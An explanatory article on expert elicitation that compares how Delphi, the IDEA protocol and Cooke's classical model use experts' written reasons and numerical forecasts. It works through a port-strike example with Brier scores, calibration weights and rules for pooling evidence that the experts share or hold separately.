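# Written reasons and aggregated probabilities in expert elicitation

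## What are a rationale and an aggregate, and how is each judged?

Expert elicitation means asking experts, through a planned procedure, for their judgements about an uncertain quantity or event. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) explains that organisations use it when they must make a decision but lack informative data. A typical subject is the likely damage from an invasive species or a new virus. The best-known procedures include Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's method, which differ in how much the experts learn about one another's answers and in how the analyst combines those answers.

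An expert can answer with a number, such as a probability, and write a rationale, which explains that number in free text. Most rationales are short. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The median length was 35 words, even after the researchers dropped rationales under ten words. Several experts usually answer the same question, so the analyst also computes an aggregate, which is a single number or distribution that represents all their answers, such as the mean or the median. The usual formulas take only the experts' numbers as input.

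### Five experts and a port strike

Suppose a shipping company asks five experts whether the dockworkers at a port will strike before the end of the year. Each expert replies in private with a probability and one sentence.

| Probability of a strike | Reason |
|---|---|
| 5% | The union has not struck for twenty years. |
| 10% | Pay talks at ports of this size end in a strike about one time in ten. |
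| 10% | Both sides were still negotiating last week. |
| 20% | Prices have risen faster than wages and the members are angry. |
| 60% | The union has just hired halls in three towns for a strike ballot. |

The expert who said 60 percent knows about the halls, and the other four do not. From the numbers alone, a reader could not tell that expert from someone who had misread the question.

The mean of the five probabilities is 21 percent. The median, the middle value when they are put in order, is 10 percent. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the five experts' odds are roughly 0.053, 0.111, 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.189, and converting back (0.189 divided by 1.189) gives a probability of about 16 percent. This calculation can also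 be described as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends that description as the most natural one.

The outlier affects the three formulas' results very differently. Without the expert at 60 percent, the mean would be 11 percent, and the median and the geometric mean of the odds would both be 10. Including that expert raises the mean by ten points and the geometric mean of the odds by six, but does not change the median. If the same expert had said 99 percent, the median would still be 10, while the mean would be 29 and the geometric mean of the odds 30.

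An outlier near zero moves the geometric mean of the odds more than it moves the mean. If the expert at 5 percent had said 0.1 percent, the mean would fall only from 21 to 20 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds would halve, from 16 to 8 percent. This is because the expert's probability would fall by only about five points, while the odds would shrink by a factor of more than fifty. If one expert says exactly zero and nobody else says 100, the geometric mean of the odds is zero whatever the others think.

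The right formula for combining experts' probabilities depends on how the experts arrived at them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this for pairs of reports. Averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, one expert gives the chance of a strike if the union is bluffing, the other gives the chance if it is serious, and nobody knows which it is. The geometric mean of the odds is correct when, for instance, both reports repeat the same evidence. If the reports rest on independent evidence and a common starting point, the analyst should multiply the odds instead. The analyst cannot tell which of these situations applies from the two probabilities alone.

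When Karvetski and colleagues pooled the first thirty forecasts on each of a set of tournament questions, the median generally beat the mean, which is consistent with the median's resistance to outliers. That resistance helps if outliers are mostly mistakes. In the port example, however, the outlier is the best-informed person on the panel, and the median of 10 percent reflects nothing of what that person knows. According to Hanea and colleagues, an equally weighted average is sensitive to any single outlier when the panel has fewer than about five members.

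### Scoring the numbers

Anyone can score a probability once the year is over. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Value | Score if they strike | Score if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
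| Mean | 21% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average of the five experts' own scores | | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The mean beats the experts' average score here whichever way things turn out. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains, the mean forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, because squared error is a convex function, one whose curve bends upwards. The gain is 0.04 under either outcome, which is exactly the variance of the five probabilities, so the more the experts disagree, the more the mean gains over a typical one of them. The guarantee compares the mean only with the average expert, and the best expert may still beat it. It also doesn't cover the median or the geometric mean of the odds, both of which do worse than the average expert if the dockers strike.

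The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a system that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, an expert who believes the probability is 20 percent, and says so, expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, which is 0.16. Rounding down to zero gives a worse expected score of 0.20. Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice today's figure for a yes-or-no question.

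A related idea is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and so on. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. It rained only half the time when they put the chance at 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when they put it under 20 percent.

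Calibration alone is not enough. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 30 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On Brier's original scale, that person scores 0.42, which is worse than the 0.19 scored by the forecaster who tried to distinguish between occasions.

None of this can be done with a single outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 10 percent will look wrong one time in ten, as Karvetski and colleagues point out. If the dockers strike, the median's score of 0.81 looks bad, but 10 percent may still have been the right number given what anybody could have known. Which forecast is better depends on how often strikes follow in situations like this one. If they follow one time in five, then over many such cases the mean will average 0.160 and the median 0.170. If they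 follow one time in ten, the median does better, with 0.090 against 0.102. These gaps are about a hundredth of a point, while the outcome of any one case moves the median's score by 0.8. If the true rate is one in five, it would take some 300 independent questions of this kind, more than all but a few panels ever answer, before the mean's expected lead over the median was twice its standard error.

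### Judging the words

A rationale has no such score, but the shipping company can telephone the halls to check whether it is true. The company can also ask whether the reason, if true, supports the number beside it. For this, the most useful thing to look for is a comparison class, a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate (how often such things happen).

One question in a 2019 forecasting tournament was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September of that year. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues quote two of the answers in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Psychologists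 call the first approach the inside view, because the forecaster reasons from the particulars of the case, and the second the outside view.

The remark about Kim may well be true, but it is hard to turn into a number, because a forecaster would need to know how often he feels ignored and how often he responds by launching a missile of that range. The remark about 2017 readily gives a rough number. The window in the question is a little over three months long, and at least five periods of that length had passed without a launch, so the probability should probably be low. The forecaster still has to use some judgement, because counting from the start of 2017 would give a higher rate than counting from the end. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues expect the outside view to do better in the long run, but they allow that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat an estimate based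 on a crude group of dissimilar cases.

In the port example, the expert who cites pay talks at similar ports is using a comparison class, and the expert who cites the union's twenty quiet years is using a rougher one. Such reasoning was less common than causal reasoning in the tournament of 2011 to 2015. Language-model scoring found causal reasoning in 77 percent of rationales and statistical reasoning, the category that includes comparison classes, in 19 percent.

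Rationales can also be judged by asking people to rate them. During the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of one another's rationales on a five-point scale, without seeing the attached probabilities. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only .07 between the average rating and the accuracy of the forecast, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings correlated much more strongly with length (.62, using the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Readers' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a Brier score. The .07 does not prove that raters cannot recognize accuracy at all, because the noise in single outcomes lowers every correlation of this kind, and in a second dataset, with a different rating question, the correlation was .19.

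### Changing minds and improving forecasts

A rationale can affect three different people, and the evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others.

Writing a rationale can change the expert's own forecast. An expert who puts the chance of a strike at 20 percent may write that the union's members are angry, then reflect that angry members are common and strikes are rare, and lower the forecast to 12 percent. To test for this effect, a researcher has to randomly assign some forecasters to give reasons and others to give only numbers, then score the forecasts both groups made before seeing anyone else's answer.

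A rationale can affect the other experts on the panel, who in this case learn about the halls. The fair comparison is with a panel that receives statistical feedback, meaning the group's numbers without the reasons. People tend to move towards the common answer just from seeing it, and without that comparison, this shift would look like an effect of the reasons.

A rationale can also affect an outsider, such as the manager at the shipping company, who made no forecast and must decide whether to send cargo through another port. Hanea and colleagues call the evidence in rationales critically important for decision-makers. The test is whether people in the manager's position decide better with the number and the reasons than with the number alone. The sentence about the halls probably helps everybody a great deal except the expert who wrote it, who already knew what it says.

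For either kind of reader, a change of mind and a gain in accuracy are separate results. Suppose the other four experts read about the halls and move from 5, 10, 10 and 20 percent to 30, 40, 40 and 50. The mean rises from 21 to 44 percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 55 points to 30. The rationale has persuaded them. If the dockers strike, the mean's Brier score improves from 0.62 to 0.31. If they do not, perhaps because this union hires halls every autumn as a bargaining move, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.19. The experts' change of mind is the same in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only that change could not tell whether the panel had learned something or been misled.

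Greater agreement among experts does not always mean greater accuracy, but agreement can be measured immediately, while the outcome may take years. RAND's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), an early work on Delphi, reports that opinions usually converged over successive rounds, most of all between the first and the second. It reports separately that accuracy also rose where the researchers could check it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how a group whose members start with a shared bias can come to agree more strongly on an answer far from the truth. Earlier research on whether social influence helps or harms a crowd's accuracy gave conflicting results, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. A panel therefore needs private estimates both before and after discussion, because without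 the second round, Hanea and colleagues note, it is hard to know whether discussion improved anyone's judgement.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often people followed a language model's predictions and how accurate their own judgments were. The 320 participants judged from a short profile whether a student had passed a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation from the model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it stood alone, but their accuracy did not measurably change in any condition. If the study had recorded only how often people followed the model, the neutral explanations would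 have looked like a success. A follow-up analysis suggested that accuracy did not improve because the explanations raised trust in the model's wrong predictions at least as much as in its right ones. The participants were lay people reading a machine's reasons about cases with known answers, a setting quite different from a panel of experts on a port strike.

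## How do Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method handle reasons and numbers?

Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's method all end with a formula that uses only numbers. In IDEA, and in most practical uses of Delphi, experts see one another's reasons and can then revise their numbers, so a reason affects the result if it persuades somebody. In Cooke's method, the analyst tests how well each expert judges uncertainty and weights their answers by the test results. The reasons go into the written record.

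### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran the first Delphi exercise at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount, answering five questionnaires about a week apart. After the first questionnaire, an interviewer asked each expert to reconstruct the reasoning behind the estimate. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest at the end. Dalkey and Helmer published the results a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), where they gave the aim as the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could provide.

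Delphi's inventors kept the experts apart because they distrusted committees. In a meeting, a forceful speaker can sway the others, people hesitate to abandon what they have said in public, and they tend to follow the majority. Questionnaires let the experts exchange arguments anonymously.

In the study that made Delphi well known, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels about the distant future, on subjects such as automation, space travel and the prevention of war. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. One of the science panel's items, the widespread use of drugs that change personality, shows at what stage reasons entered the process.

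In the first round the panellists only proposed possible breakthroughs and wrote no reasons. In the second they spread their probabilities over several future periods, and the RAND team worked out the year by which each panellist thought the event as likely as not to have happened. The median of these years was 2050. In the third round, anyone whose year fell outside a stated period had to explain briefly why, and the median fell to 2000. In the fourth round the panel saw the majority's date alongside the minority's argument that the change would take fifty years or more because the research had barely begun and the public would object. The final median was 1983.

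Everybody on the panel could read the minority's argument, and the group then moved seventeen years in the opposite direction. The argument didn't necessarily cause this shift, because some panellists had come or gone between rounds and Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item. They only conjectured that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range of answers.

Classical Delphi uses the quartiles, the two values that mark off the middle half of the answers, to determine who must explain their answer. According to *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organisers invite respondents outside the middle half to defend their answers or re-evaluate them. In the port example, the middle half runs from 10 to 20 percent. The experts at 5 and 60 percent have to explain their answers, so the whole panel learns the news about the union halls. Another expert has the panel's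 clearest base rate, from pay talks at similar ports, but writes nothing because their answer of 10 percent falls within the middle half.

The rule also lets outliers avoid explaining their estimates by moving closer to the group. An expert at 60 percent who does not feel like writing can move to 20. A panel could therefore converge even if no argument persuaded anyone.

Brown describes a fuller version in which everybody writes, using a forecast of the world's population in 2000 as the example.

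| Round | What panellists receive | What they send back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | An estimate, and a rating of their own competence |
| 2 | The median and the middle half of the estimates | A revised estimate and their reasons |
| 3 | The new median and middle half, and a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates | A revised estimate and criticism of the reasons they find unconvincing |
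| 4 | The new median and middle half, and a summary of the counter-arguments | A final estimate |

For example, panellists with low estimates cited the spread of birth control, and those with high estimates cited medical advances that would lower the death rate. The panellists read one another's reasons only in summaries written by the organisers, who may leave out a detail such as "three towns".

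After the last round the analyst takes the median, so a reason changes the result only if it leads experts to revise their estimates in a way that shifts the median. If the note about the halls persuades only the expert at 20 percent, who moves to 50, the port panel's median stays at 10. If it persuades all four of the others, and they move to 30, 40, 40 and 50, the median rises to 40.

Many Delphi studies include no written reasons. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) defines the method by anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds, and a group answer that the analyst computes, none of which requires an explanation. Dalkey's subjects were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered questions such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. The researchers knew the answers, so they could score the groups at once. Between rounds the subjects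 normally saw only the median and quartiles, though some experiments added more. Likewise, according to RAND's 1968 account, feedback usually consists of statistical summaries.

This makes the research on Delphi hard to interpret. A review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), compared Delphi groups with groups whose separate answers the researchers simply combined. The Delphi groups did better in twelve studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. These results support the combination of rounds and feedback, but they don't show whether reasons contributed anything.

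### IDEA

The IDEA protocol restores the discussion between experts that Delphi's inventors had removed, and has each expert make a private estimate before and after it. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a modified Delphi procedure. The guide is for conservation scientists, who often rely on informal expert judgement because they have little money for anything else. The protocol can run remotely on a modest budget.

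In the first stage, Investigate, each expert studies the question and answers it alone. If the question is about a quantity, the answer has four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The order is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts consider both extremes before they give a best guess, and then state how confident they are in their range, which is easier than finding a range that deserves exactly 90 percent confidence. The analyst then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert thinks a strike would last between 2 and 12 days, with a best guess of 5, and is 60 percent confident in that range. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best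 guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The 3 days below it become 4.5 and the 7 days above it become 10.5, so the new range is 0.5 to 15.5 days. For a yes-or-no event, such as whether there will be a strike, experts usually give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability.

All the experts, including those whose estimates fall in the middle, write down their reasons and sources along with these numbers. The port panel would therefore discuss both the base rate from similar ports and the union halls.

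In the second stage, Discuss, the facilitator shows the panel all the estimates, without names, and the reasons for them. The experts then discuss them in a room, on a call or by email. The facilitator asks what could make the highest and lowest answers right, and checks that everyone has understood the question the same way. For example, one expert may have counted a two-hour walkout as a strike while the others had not. The experts do not have to reach agreement.

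In the third stage, Estimate, each expert answers again in private. The reasons can affect the numbers at this stage, but only through the experts who have read or heard them. In the last stage, Aggregate, the analyst combines the second answers, usually by taking an equally weighted mean. Because a mean uses every answer, a single expert's revision changes the result. If the expert at 20 percent goes up to 50, the port panel's mean rises from 21 to 27 percent, while Delphi's median would not have changed.

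In an IDEA discussion, an expert can ask about a reason and get an answer within a minute, whereas a Delphi panellist has to wait for the next questionnaire. But forceful speakers can also sway the discussion. To guard against this influence, IDEA has experts make their second estimates privately, so an expert who kept quiet during the discussion can still disagree on paper. In a few small experiments with students, Dalkey found that face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not.

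### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed his method in the 1980s and described it in a 1991 book. His method leaves the experts' answers unchanged and is meant to identify which experts deserve the most weight, whereas Delphi and IDEA are meant to improve the answers by showing experts what other people answered.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure for Cooke's method. The analyst first prepares seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. One or two specialists help write them and then cannot sit on the panel. Next, each expert answers the seed questions and the questions of interest, traditionally in a one-to-one interview. Some analysts hold a workshop and allow discussion beforehand, mainly to clear up ambiguities.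 The experts know in advance how the analyst will score and combine their answers, and accept the rule before anyone has seen the result.

An answer consists of three percentiles. An expert might say that there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below 30, a 50 percent chance that it is below 50, and a 95 percent chance that it is below 70. The method is rarely used for yes-or-no questions, and its standard software does not support them. The shipping company would therefore have to ask about a quantity, such as the percentage of its capacity that the port will use in December, for which a strike would produce a low figure.

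#### The calibration score

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5 percent of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45 percent in each of the two middle ones, and 5 percent in the highest. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst counts where the true values actually fell, converts the counts into shares, and computes

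2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ are the expected ones. The sum is the relative entropy of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones. It is zero when they match and grows as they move apart.

The calibration score is the p-value of this statistic, which is the probability that an expert with accurate percentiles would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a good approximation when there are many seeds. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

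An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 has a statistic of zero and a score of 1. An expert with 5 in each interval gave ranges that missed the truth ten times in twenty questions, when they should have missed it about twice. For this second expert, the two outer intervals each contribute 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05), or 0.402, and the two middle ones each contribute 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45), or −0.147. The sum is 0.511, and multiplying by 40 gives a statistic of 20.4, which has a p-value of about 0.00014.

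The score falls quickly as the number of misses rises. It is 0.62 with four misses, two at each end, and the other true values split evenly around the median. It is 0.10 with six misses and 0.006 with eight.

Cooke's method scores an expert's answers as a set rather than averaging the Brier score across questions. Cooke (2022) explains why in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, using the example of a coin. Someone who gives heads a 50 percent chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same total from any score that, like the Brier score, is calculated question by question, whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. In the second case the forecaster was obviously wrong about the coin, but only a score calculated from the whole set of answers can detect the error.

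#### The information score and the weights

An expert can pass the calibration test with ranges so wide that they are of little use. If all 20 true values fell inside an expert's ranges, ten on each side of the median, the calibration score would still be 0.24. The method therefore also scores how concentrated each answer is. For one question, the information score is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the fraction of the full range that interval i takes up. The full range normally runs from the lowest to the highest value that anyone on the panel gave (for a seed question, the true value counts too), plus a tenth of that distance at each end. For percentages the analyst can use 0 to 100. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 then give intervals that take up 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of the range, and a score of 1.15. Percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 give 0.55. An expert's overall information score is the average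 over all the seed questions.

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and sets the product to zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Each expert's weight is their product divided by the panel's total. In an imaginary panel of three experts with a cutoff of 0.05, Expert A typically gives values like 30, 50 and 70 for the percentiles, while B and C give values like 40, 50 and 60.

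| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product before cutoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 44% |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.15 | 0.00016 | 0 |
| C | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 56% |

Expert C gets more weight than A, whose calibration is perfect, because C's ranges are half as wide and miss only slightly too often. C's higher information score more than makes up for the difference in calibration. B would need an information score of about 4,000 to match A's product, but the highest that Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in older studies was 3.81. Even without a cutoff, B's weight would be about 0.01%.

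The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Suppose the three experts' answers imply chances of 20, 60 and 10 percent that the port will use less than half its capacity in December. Equal weights would give 30 percent, but the performance weights give 14 percent.

Suppose also that only B knows about the union halls, and has written an excellent page about them. The weights stay the same because neither formula takes text as an input. B's page could affect the result only if A and C learned its contents before they answered, for instance at a workshop, and changed their own percentiles.

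This strictness is defensible. B's record shows that B is far too confident, and overconfident people can write convincing pages. An analyst free to reward good writing could also reward conclusions the client would like. In the geopolitical tournament, forecasters' ratings of one another's rationales had almost no relation to accuracy. But the weight measures only how well B expresses uncertainty, not whether the union has hired the halls.

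The cutoff also ensures that experts who want as much weight as possible do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. Brier wanted the same from a score. The theory does not fix the cutoff's level, and Cooke lists three choices: the level that gives the combined distribution the highest score, a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or a level low enough to keep every expert in. The highest-scoring level usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

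#### What happens to the recorded reasons

In a study of this kind, the analyst is the main reader of the experts' reasons during the elicitation. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) say that one-to-one interviews take time and money but let the analyst probe an expert's reasoning more thoroughly. The analyst records that reasoning, and according to Cooke, the results always include every expert's rationale, even those of experts with no weight.

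Hanea and Nane insist that an expert with zero weight still has value. An expert often gets zero weight because others have already supplied the same knowledge. The expert's percentiles also help set the full range for each question, which can matter a good deal. In a study of how melting ice sheets might raise sea levels, two experts held all the weight, but removing a third from the panel would have cut the combined answer's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

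So the manager at the shipping company would receive a figure of 14 percent and, in the same document, B's page about the halls. The method has no rule for combining them, so the manager has to decide whether the page justifies departing from the figure.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Most individual experts do badly on the calibration test. Hanea and Nane report that 73 percent of those 322 experts scored below 0.05. Combining their distributions helps a lot, whatever the weights. Across 74 studies, fewer than 7 percent of 222 combined distributions scored below 0.05, and a third of the 222 used equal weights. Performance weights therefore have to improve on equal weighting, which already works fairly well.

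The easy test scores the weights on the same seed questions that produced them. Cooke reports results for 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts and 693 seed questions. Performance weights scored better than equal weights on calibration in 45 studies, on information in 56 and on the product of the two scores in 53. Some of the differences in calibration are too small to mean much. When Hanea and Nane set those aside in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weights were clearly better calibrated in 51 percent of the studies and equal weights in 8 percent. In the rest, the difference was too small to favor either.

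A fairer test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. The questions of interest would be ideal, but their true answers are seldom known in time. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi therefore split the seed questions, derived the weights from about 80 percent of them, and scored both kinds of combination on the rest. With ten seed questions there are 45 ways to hold back two, and they averaged over all of them. Performance weights had the higher product in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. The product for performance weights was typically 1.63 times the product for equal weights.

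All of that gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-back questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for Cooke's weights. Both figures are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly accurate assessor would average, so Cooke and colleagues reasonably regard the loss as modest. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90 percent range, which helps someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. But someone who mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises would find little reason here to prefer Cooke's weights to equal ones. The product is also Cooke's own measure, and it favours the kind of answer his weights are designed to find.

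The advantage was largest in studies where the performance weights put everything on the single best expert, with a ratio of 2.0 compared with 1.4 in the other studies. Many of the method's best results therefore came from one expert rather than from combining the panel's answers.

Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best guess from a panel: averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of their equally weighted combined distribution, and taking the median of the performance-weighted one. Errors from averaging the medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging whole distributions. By these figures, performance weighting reduces the error by a further 11 or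 12 percent, but this was measured on the same seed questions the analysts had used to derive the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are better than others at the task. The apparent differences might be noise, for example because one expert was tired or got easy questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each panel's answers to each seed question and randomly reassigned them among the panel's members, 1,000 times. This doesn't change the equally weighted average, but it removes any lasting difference between experts. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95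 percent of the averages from the reshuffled panels in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

### Objections to the seed questions

Cooke's method depends entirely on the seeds, and there are usually few of them, most often ten. With ten, a perfect calibration score would require half a true value in each outer interval, which is impossible, so even an accurate expert can score at most 0.83. A score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. Hanea and Nane show how crude the test is with ten seeds. In their example, two experts give identical answers except for four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because of how the method counts a true value that falls exactly on a percentile.

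Supporters reply that nobody should read the scores so finely. Hanea and Nane would treat any calibration score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. Cooke concedes that ten seed questions reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that panels usually have large differences, since calibration scores within a panel vary by several orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of dropping expert B, but it gives less support for weighting C at 56 percent and A at 44 percent. Hanea and Nane also recommend more seed questions than the eight to ten Cooke first proposed, with at least 15 when the experts have no more than 35 questions of interest and at least a day to answer them.

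Small sets of seeds can also make the weights unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight on at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues rightly conclude that their tests support the general practice of weighting by performance but do not validate the particular weights in any one study.

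The results may also depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses, since a different set might favour different experts. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the experts' own subject that can be checked shortly after the elicitation, such as figures in an official report due the following month. Their next choices are past facts from the same subject that the experts have not seen, and predictions from a neighbouring subject. Past facts from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Seeds should require the same kind of thinking as the questions of interest and should not just test memory. Hanea and Nane also ask analysts to publish all their questions so that readers can at least judge whether the seeds were suitable.

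Hanea and Nane cite two critics, Bolger and Rowe, who hold that only experimental evidence can settle whether unequal weights are useful. Comparing two formulas on the same set of answers does not really need an experiment, because only the formula differs. But rescoring old answers cannot show whether a panel that follows Cooke's method does better than a similar panel that follows Delphi or IDEA, because the procedures differ too.

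The hardest case is an event without precedent, and Hanea and Nane describe a mild version. Biologists had no data on how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently begun to infect, so they needed estimates. The analysts took their seed questions from the same parasite in another oyster and from a related parasite in the same oyster. This seems sensible, but Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring subjects. Even a change in the type of question can matter. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on one another.

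When an event has no precedent, the analyst has to decide which past events are similar enough to test the experts on, and experts who disagree about the event may well disagree about that too. The cross-validation and the reshuffling test don't help here, because both use only questions with known answers. Performance weights are justified for such an event only if skill on the seed questions carries over to it. An analyst who rejects that assumption has to weight the experts equally, and the written reasons are then among the few things that distinguish one expert's number from another's.

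## What information does an average of probabilities lose?

The right way to combine two experts' probabilities depends on whether they relied on the same evidence, and an average ignores this. Suppose two experts each start from even odds on the dock strike, look into it, and arrive at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a strike is coming than if it is not. Each expert's evidence must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4, but the two could have relied on the same evidence or on different evidence.

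| What the experts know | Right pooled odds | Right pooled probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the same union newsletter, worth 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Both read the newsletter, worth 2, and each also has a private source, worth 2 | 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1 | 89% | 80% |
| Each has a separate source, worth 4 | 4 × 4, or 16 to 1 | 94% | 80% |

The median and the geometric mean of the odds are also 80 percent in every row. The difference between the rows matters to the shipping company, because the chance that the dockers keep working is 20 percent in the top row and only 6 percent in the bottom one.

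Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, and even separate observations may not be. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two experts have each seen a different flip, both heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. Multiplying their odds gives 4 to 1, or 80 percent, but the correct probability is 75 percent because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias and so partly repeat each other.

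### A model of overlapping evidence

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which reasons are valuable because they reveal overlaps in experts' evidence. The model divides the panel's evidence into pieces according to who holds it. For example, only experts 1 and 2 hold one piece, and only experts 1, 2 and 4 hold another. An expert's probability reveals the sum of that expert's pieces, measured in log odds, while a rationale reveals the pieces themselves.

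The experts report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. If the earlier experts gave reasons, the next one can see which of their own evidence is new and add only that. If the earlier experts gave only numbers, the next one has to estimate how much of their own evidence those numbers already reflect.

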